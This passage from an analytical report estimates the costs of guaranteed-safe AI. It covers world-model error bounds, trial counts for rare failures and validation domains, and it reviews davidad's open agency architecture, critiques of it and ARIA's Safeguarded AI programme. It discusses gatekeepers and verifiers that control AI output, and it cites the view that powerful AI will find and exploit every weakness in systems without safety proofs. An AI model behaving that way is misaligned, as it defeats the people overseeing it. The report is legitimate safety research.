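With *e* = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, the error is at most 0.01, or one percentage point. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, this proves only that the real chance is at most 1.1%.

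The battery's controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. At the same *e*, the bound exceeds 100% within the year and so guarantees nothing. If the limit on harm is 0.001 a year and the operator reserves half of that for model error, *e* can be no more than about five in a billion. Data alone cannot establish such accuracy. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of even 0.00001 would take 2.5 billion independent observations, or about 24,000 years of readings at one every five minutes.

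The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every error makes harm more likely. A mistake about household demand at 3 a.m., when the transformer is nearly idle, may not matter. Engineers can also replace exact probabilities with ranges. If the real probabilities always lie within the ranges, the bound needs no added error term, but the system gives up some performance to stay safe across the whole range.

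### How many trials a rare failure takes

Engineers can also test the prediction of harm directly. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million. A system must be considerably safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. Even if its true failure rate were a tenth of the target, it would fail at least once in about 26% of three-million-trial tests.

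If each evening counts as a trial, three million trials on one street would take over 8,000 years. Ten thousand similar streets could produce that many in 300 evenings, but the trials would not be independent, because a single heatwave could overload transformers on many streets at once. The 300 evenings also might not include a heatwave.

### Getting by with fewer trials

Engineers can reduce the number of trials if they know something about how failures happen. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative.

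Suppose the transformer overloads only if both the controller's safety filter and a separate circuit breaker fail. If the two fail independently and each fails less than once in a thousand demands, both fail together less than once in a million. For 95% confidence in the combined claim, each part needs about 3,700 trials without a failure, or 7,400 in total, compared with three million to test the combined claim directly.

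The saving depends on the filter and the breaker failing independently. If both rely on the same temperature sensor, and a fault in it disables them together once in 10,000 demands, the actual failure rate is at least 100 times the target. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that monitors, shields and planners can share sensors or clocks, and recommends stating every assumption of independence explicitly.

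Physical limits can make some trials unnecessary. If the battery's electronics cannot draw more than 20 kilowatts, whatever the neural network commands, a transformer rated at 100 kilowatts is safe as long as the households draw less than 80 kilowatts. Engineers then need to predict the households' demand but not the network's behaviour.

*Rare-event sampling* reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate a small probability of failure. Suppose a simulated transformer must pass three temperatures before it fails, and has a 1% chance of going from each stage to the next, so the overall probability is one in a million. Estimating that directly with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. If engineers restart the simulation from states that have already reached each stage, about 90,000 runs are ideally enough. The result is still the probability of failure in the model,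 so it will be wrong if the model's cooling rate is wrong.

### Conditions outside the model's range

A model validated at outdoor temperatures up to 30°C may be wrong at 38°C. NASA distinguishes the *domain of validation*, the region enclosing all the conditions in which the model has matched measurements, from the *domain of operation*, the conditions in which people use the real system. A safety guarantee needs a justified bound on the model's error wherever the domain of operation extends beyond the domain of validation.

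*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains the University of York's approach to this problem. It separates prediction, which estimates what will happen, from assurance, which requires justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. For example, a car's world model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but assurance also requires knowing how worsening visibility during a journey changes the risk, which is a causal question. The car must detect when conditions leave the range in which engineers validated it, and then work out what this means for safe driving.

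*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) presents York's proposed answer, a model that combines explicit rules, probabilities and causal links in a machine-checkable form and defines the conditions in which a system can operate safely. The paper illustrates the method with hazard analysis for self-driving cars. The examples show how engineers could derive safety requirements, but not how reliably a car would detect that it had left its safe operating conditions.

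Detection involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose an alarm sounds when the transformer's daily peak temperature is more than three standard deviations from the model's prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, a correct model will cause about one false alarm a year. If the transformer starts to run one standard deviation hotter, the alarm will take about six weeks to sound, on average. Combining several days' readings would detect the change sooner but would not reveal a danger that doesn't affect temperature, such as a corroded earth connection.

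Better calibration also cannot reveal a hazard that none of the model's hypotheses include, as *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out. When evidence no longer supports the model's assumptions, the system should revise the model, gather more data, hand over the decision or refuse to act. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an AI agent that leaves its certified operating range loses every guarantee that depends on that range and switches to a minimal-risk response. For the battery, that response could be low output until an engineer has checked the transformer.

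### What has changed since 2023

The National Academies concluded that digital twins need continual validation, because the physical system, its sensors and the decisions that depend on the twin all change. They found gaps in methods for validating a twin while it runs and for conditions beyond the available data. Methods for judging accuracy were mature for some models of a single physical process, but less so for models learned from data or built from several connected parts. The National Academies also described deciding whether a twin is fit for its purpose as an open mathematical problem.

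Guidance has improved since then. NASA's 2024 standard added requirements to track defects and assess risks, and it now separates the assessment of a model from the assessment of the results of each use. NASA (2025) revised the accompanying handbook to cover AI models. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies V&V 40 to part of a knee implant, using a simulation to choose which size to put through physical fatigue tests. That example still relies on a physical test after the simulation, but a proof about a catastrophe could not rely on such a test.

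In October 2026, *Towards Safe World Models* still listed as future work how to calibrate uncertainty when sensors are blocked or delayed, and how a system should plan when it cannot tell what state it is in.

### The cost of maintenance

The National Academies also found that the literature on digital twins focuses mostly on building them rather than maintaining them. Few maintenance costs for working twins have been published. Spending by Advanced Simulation and Computing, the US programme that simulates nuclear weapons, offers a rough substitute. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request lists $74.5 million for the programme's verification and validation in 2026, thirty years after it began. That figure covers work on new codes as well as maintenance, and the programme is far larger than most twins.

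Engineers may have to repeat some of the validation after adding a sensor or repairing a transformer, and a major change can require a new model. When the model changes, the verifier has to recheck the controller against it, and engineers may have to rebuild the controller's shield. As with seL4, the amount of work probably depends more on how many assumptions a change affects than on how large the change is.

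Maintenance can also reduce income. Suppose the battery earns 100 a year at high output and 60 a year at low output, and must run at low output whenever its model is out of service. Thirty days of repairs and checks would cost about 3.3% of its annual income.

### Updating the model or accepting more caution

As measurements age, the operator can pay for new ones or require the controller to be safe under a wider range of conditions. In the earlier example, ruling out a hidden fault in the transformer was worth 25 a year. An inspection that cost 60 would therefore pay for itself if the result stayed valid for three years, but not if it had to be repeated every two years.

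Uncertainty often grows gradually. Suppose an update costs *C*, and each year since the last update adds *g* to the annual income lost to caution. With an update every τ years, the average annual cost is

*C*/τ + *g*τ/2,

which is lowest when τ = √(2*C*/*g*). If *C* is 10 and *g* is 5, the best interval is two years and the cost is 10 a year. Updating every year or every four years would cost 12.5. If cheaper sensors or AI engineers cut the cost of an update to 2.5, the best interval would fall to one year and the annual cost to 5. Making updates four times cheaper would therefore halve the combined cost of maintenance and caution.

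This calculation assumes that the operator knows how fast the uncertainty grows. It also assumes that updating the model recovers income, but new measurements may show that the transformer is more worn than the model assumed. In that case, the old guarantee had allowed the battery to run harder than was safe, and correcting it reduces income.

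## Projections for complete guaranteed-safe systems

The only estimates of the total cost of a complete guaranteed-safe system are projections by supporters and critics, and most of these are not quantified.

### The open agency architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which David Dalrymple published in 2022 under his online name, davidad, proposes the most ambitious design. AI services would help people write a formal model of the world and state which outcomes to avoid. Other services would search for a policy, and a verifier would check it against the model before anyone used it. Dalrymple wanted a system powerful enough to protect humanity from dangerous AI, so the model would have to cover far more than a battery and an electrical transformer.

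He thought the plan would work if four hypotheses were true:

- People can build, with AI's help, a world model that is accurate enough and that human experts understand.
- A set of conditions that people can understand is enough to rule out catastrophe.
- AI can make it feasible to verify policies against the model, soon enough for developers to gain by switching.
- Training can limit how far ahead a policy acts, so that its effects do not become permanent.

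He judged all four plausible but gave no costs. In 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated.

The first cost comparison comes from *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread. It reports his belief that the world model would be one of humanity's largest science projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. No budget supports the comparison. The collider cost several billion dollars to build, whereas the United States has spent very roughly $20 billion since 1996 on simulating nuclear weapons alone. One reviewer of the plan found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the collider.

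The time projections are more specific. Dalrymple's roadmap projected that leading AI companies would commit to the plan by 2028 and that an international consortium would be building the system by 2029. Kolly and Segerie thought the major companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing. They called this a "high alignment tax". One reader guessed that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. All these figures are estimates by informed people, and none was calculated by adding up estimates for individual tasks.

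One of the two authors later reviewed the plan's progress. Dalrymple had been better than expected at winning money and allies, but after two years the early prototypes had not appeared. These were to include a small video-game world for testing the method and then a model of an electricity grid. The lack of prototypes was the reviewer's greatest concern, because they could have shown cheaply whether the approach works.

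### Whether the world is too expensive to model

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that cheap proofs would not reduce the largest costs. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would first require modelling what it does in a human body and measuring the body's starting state. Dickson says that such measurements are often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was near the limit of the science, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A Google project took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. These figures are measurements, but Dickson's conclusion that strong guarantees are out of reach in the near term is a judgement.

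*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mainly argues that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for a safety proof. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a body, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in.

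Testing surface proteins avoids an impossible modelling task but reduces performance, since the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It also works only if the modellers know every route to harm. Dickson mentions that somebody could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a test of surface proteins would miss. According to the reply itself, a full system of this kind is too hard for current capabilities.

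Dickson also doubts that AI will make modelling easier soon enough. Experts have already spent on the order of millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and proof systems, so even a great many expert-level AI workers might not be decisive. This argument is weak where labour is the obstacle, because ten thousand AI agents working day and night would supply five million hours in three weeks. It is much stronger where the obstacle is an experiment, such as observing how a transformer ages, that more agents cannot speed up.

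Human behaviour raises a similar difficulty. A reader of the 2023 explanation asked whether the world model would have to include economics and politics, since simulating hundreds of millions of intelligent agents might take too much computation. Another commenter, guessing at Dalrymple's view, answered that a coarse model of society would do if the system acted only for short periods and the specification concerned physical harm to people. This commenter remained sceptical until somebody produced a mathematical definition of the boundaries the AI must not cross.

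### Whether a guaranteed system could compete

Verification can also restrict how developers build an AI. One critic of the 2023 plan argued that competition will determine the design of powerful AI, and that a design suited to formal checking would probably lose. This objection applied to the plan because it required a policy that a verifier could analyse. Steve Omohundro's answer is to leave the AI's design unrestricted and put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The gatekeeper lets through only solutions that come with a valid proof.

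*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), by Omohundro and Max Tegmark, makes the most uncompromising case for proofs. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro says that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness in a system that has no safety proof. If so, an unguaranteed system is the wrong baseline for measuring penalties, because its output would not last. He says that checking a proof is simple and takes few resources, but he gives no figure for the resources needed to produce the models and specifications.

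In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, disputes the economics. He welcomes verified software but thinks it will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people would still use general AI for those tasks. He adds that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality. He, too, gives no numbers to support these judgements.

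His sharpest complaint, in a comment on the same post as Omohundro's, is that advocates discuss feasibility in closed, well-understood domains but justify the work by the dangers of general AI. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work it could cover. The post had suggested electricity grids, supply chains and research planning, ruled out chatbots, and argued that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage. Nobody in the discussion estimated the share, although the total cost of requiring guarantees depends heavily on it.

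### The Safeguarded AI programme

The nearest thing to a test of these projections is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the British research agency ARIA has run since mid-2024. In his first thesis for the programme, Dalrymple hoped to convince governments and AI developers that AI with quantitative guarantees could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in under 15 years. In the meantime, it would have to deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

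The second target allows a loss of up to 95% for more than a decade. Dalrymple used game theory to reason about two rivals who each choose between guaranteed-safe and mainstream AI. Both would rather race if the safe route is too slow and yields too little, but if it is quick and productive enough, each prefers it as long as the other chooses it too.

He assumed that the restrictions last *T* years, during which AI delivers a fraction α₀ of its unconstrained value, and that the full value is available afterwards. With a discount factor γ for each year, the share of value kept in the long run is

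α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

He took γ from a US interest rate of 5.33%. The table applies the formula to his scenarios.

| Scenario | Years of restriction | Value kept in those years | Value kept in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people saw the safe route in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| Dalrymple's limits for an acceptable plan | 15 | 5% | 49% |
| How people would see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
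| What would then be true | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

The thesis gives only the 66% figure, and its chart rounds the 16.9% up to 20%. Delay matters more than performance in this model. When 5% of the value is kept, shortening the restrictions from 15 years to 10 raises the long-run share by 13 percentage points. Raising the value kept from 5% to 16.9% over ten years adds only 5 points. The years and percentages are assumptions, and no measurement supports them.

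The programme also had practical goals. One team was to train a controller for an important system, prove bounds on its risk, and show in simulation that it beat uncertified controllers on performance and resilience. Other teams were to put such a system into real use. The simulation would have supplied the comparison that the projections lack.

ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. It had planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the budget, to a single non-profit for the machine learning, but moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no applicant.

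ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, though existing projects could finish. The applications part of the programme now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's latest call for proposals, teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, said the thesis changed in May 2026 because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient. She expects verified AI to bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials.

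The goal in the first thesis was a net present value of billions of pounds in at least one such area. The two projections are compatible, since £300 million a year forever is worth about £5.6 billion at Dalrymple's discount rate. But both cover the benefits of mature use, and neither includes an estimate of how much the guarantee itself would reduce them.

The programme's history supports the projection that AI would soon help with proofs and counts against the hope of quick international agreement. It does not yet show whether guaranteed-safe systems can be competitive. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as the first demonstration, which could show that proofs about important software are affordable. But a firewall needs no model of the weather or of household demand, so its cost would be a poor guide to the cost of a guarantee for a power grid. Ammann hopes to reach systems like power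 grids later, and has left open whether to invite more applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

### Combining the losses

Without a measured system, one can still estimate how separate losses might add up. Let *r* be the performance loss from robustness, *f* the loss from a filter or fallback controller, and *s* the slowdown from run-time checks. Output relative to the same system without a guarantee is then

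(1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)/(1 + *s*).

Both of the following cases are illustrations.

| | Robustness loss | Filter loss | Slowdown | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable case | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Unfavourable case | 15% | 3% | 20% | 0.69 |

The guarantee reduces output by about 5% in the favourable case and about 31% in the unfavourable case. Robustness and slowdown account for nearly all of the larger loss. Removing the filter's 3% loss would raise relative output only from 0.69 to 0.71.

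The formula assumes that each loss removes its full percentage of the performance left after the others, but losses can overlap. If a cautious policy already avoids every action that the filter would block, the filter never intervenes, and including its 3% loss would count the effect of the same caution twice. Such overlap is likely when the policy and the filter use the same set of world models.

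Losses can also make each other worse. A slower check makes a fallback controller take over earlier, which can increase the filter loss. The product could therefore be too high or too low, and only testing the whole system would show which.

Slowdown matters only when time or computing limits the output. A battery controller that decides every five minutes performs just as well if each decision takes 20% longer, so its unfavourable figure rises to 0.82. At the other extreme, a language-model agent may be charged for every token. If it lost 24% of its tasks, as GPT-5.5 did with multi-CaMeL, and used 2.8 times as many tokens, as GPT-4o did with CaMeL, it would complete about 0.27 times as many tasks per token.

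These figures apply only where a guarantee is possible. If guaranteed-safe AI could do a share *c* of the work that unconstrained AI does, measured by value, society would keep *c* times the relative output. To reach Dalrymple's 5%, guaranteed-safe AI would have to cover about 5.3% of the work in the favourable case and 7.3% in the unfavourable one. At 10% coverage, society would forgo 90% of AI's value even if the guarantee didn't reduce output. Coverage could therefore matter far more than the losses within each system, unless people are allowed to use AI without guarantees for the rest of the work.

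### Spreading the cost of a world model

Relative output does not include development cost. Developers pay much of that cost once and can spread it over every system that shares the world model. In another illustrative example, a £50 million world model costs £5 million per deployment across ten deployments and £50,000 across a thousand.

Whether that is affordable depends on what each deployment earns. Suppose each would earn £2 million over its life without a guarantee, and a guarantee reduces that by 5%, or £100,000. With ten deployments, each one's £5 million share of the world model's cost is more than it would earn. With a thousand, the guarantee costs £150,000 per deployment, or 7.5% of the £2 million. Lost output accounts for £100,000 of that and the world model for £50,000.

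Some costs recur at every site. If fitting the model to each transformer and validating it there costs £200,000, the world model costs £5.2 million per deployment with ten deployments and £250,000 with a thousand. Further sharing then saves little, because the cost per deployment cannot fall below £200,000. Reusing the model for a new AI system at the same site avoids most of this expense, provided that the equipment has not changed and the new system acts only in conditions for which the model has been validated.

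Sharing a model also spreads its mistakes. If a thousand batteries rely on a model with the wrong cooling rate, one heatwave could overload transformers in many towns on the same day. The more operators share a model, the more money is worth spending to check it, so its total cost may rise with the number of users even as the cost per user falls.
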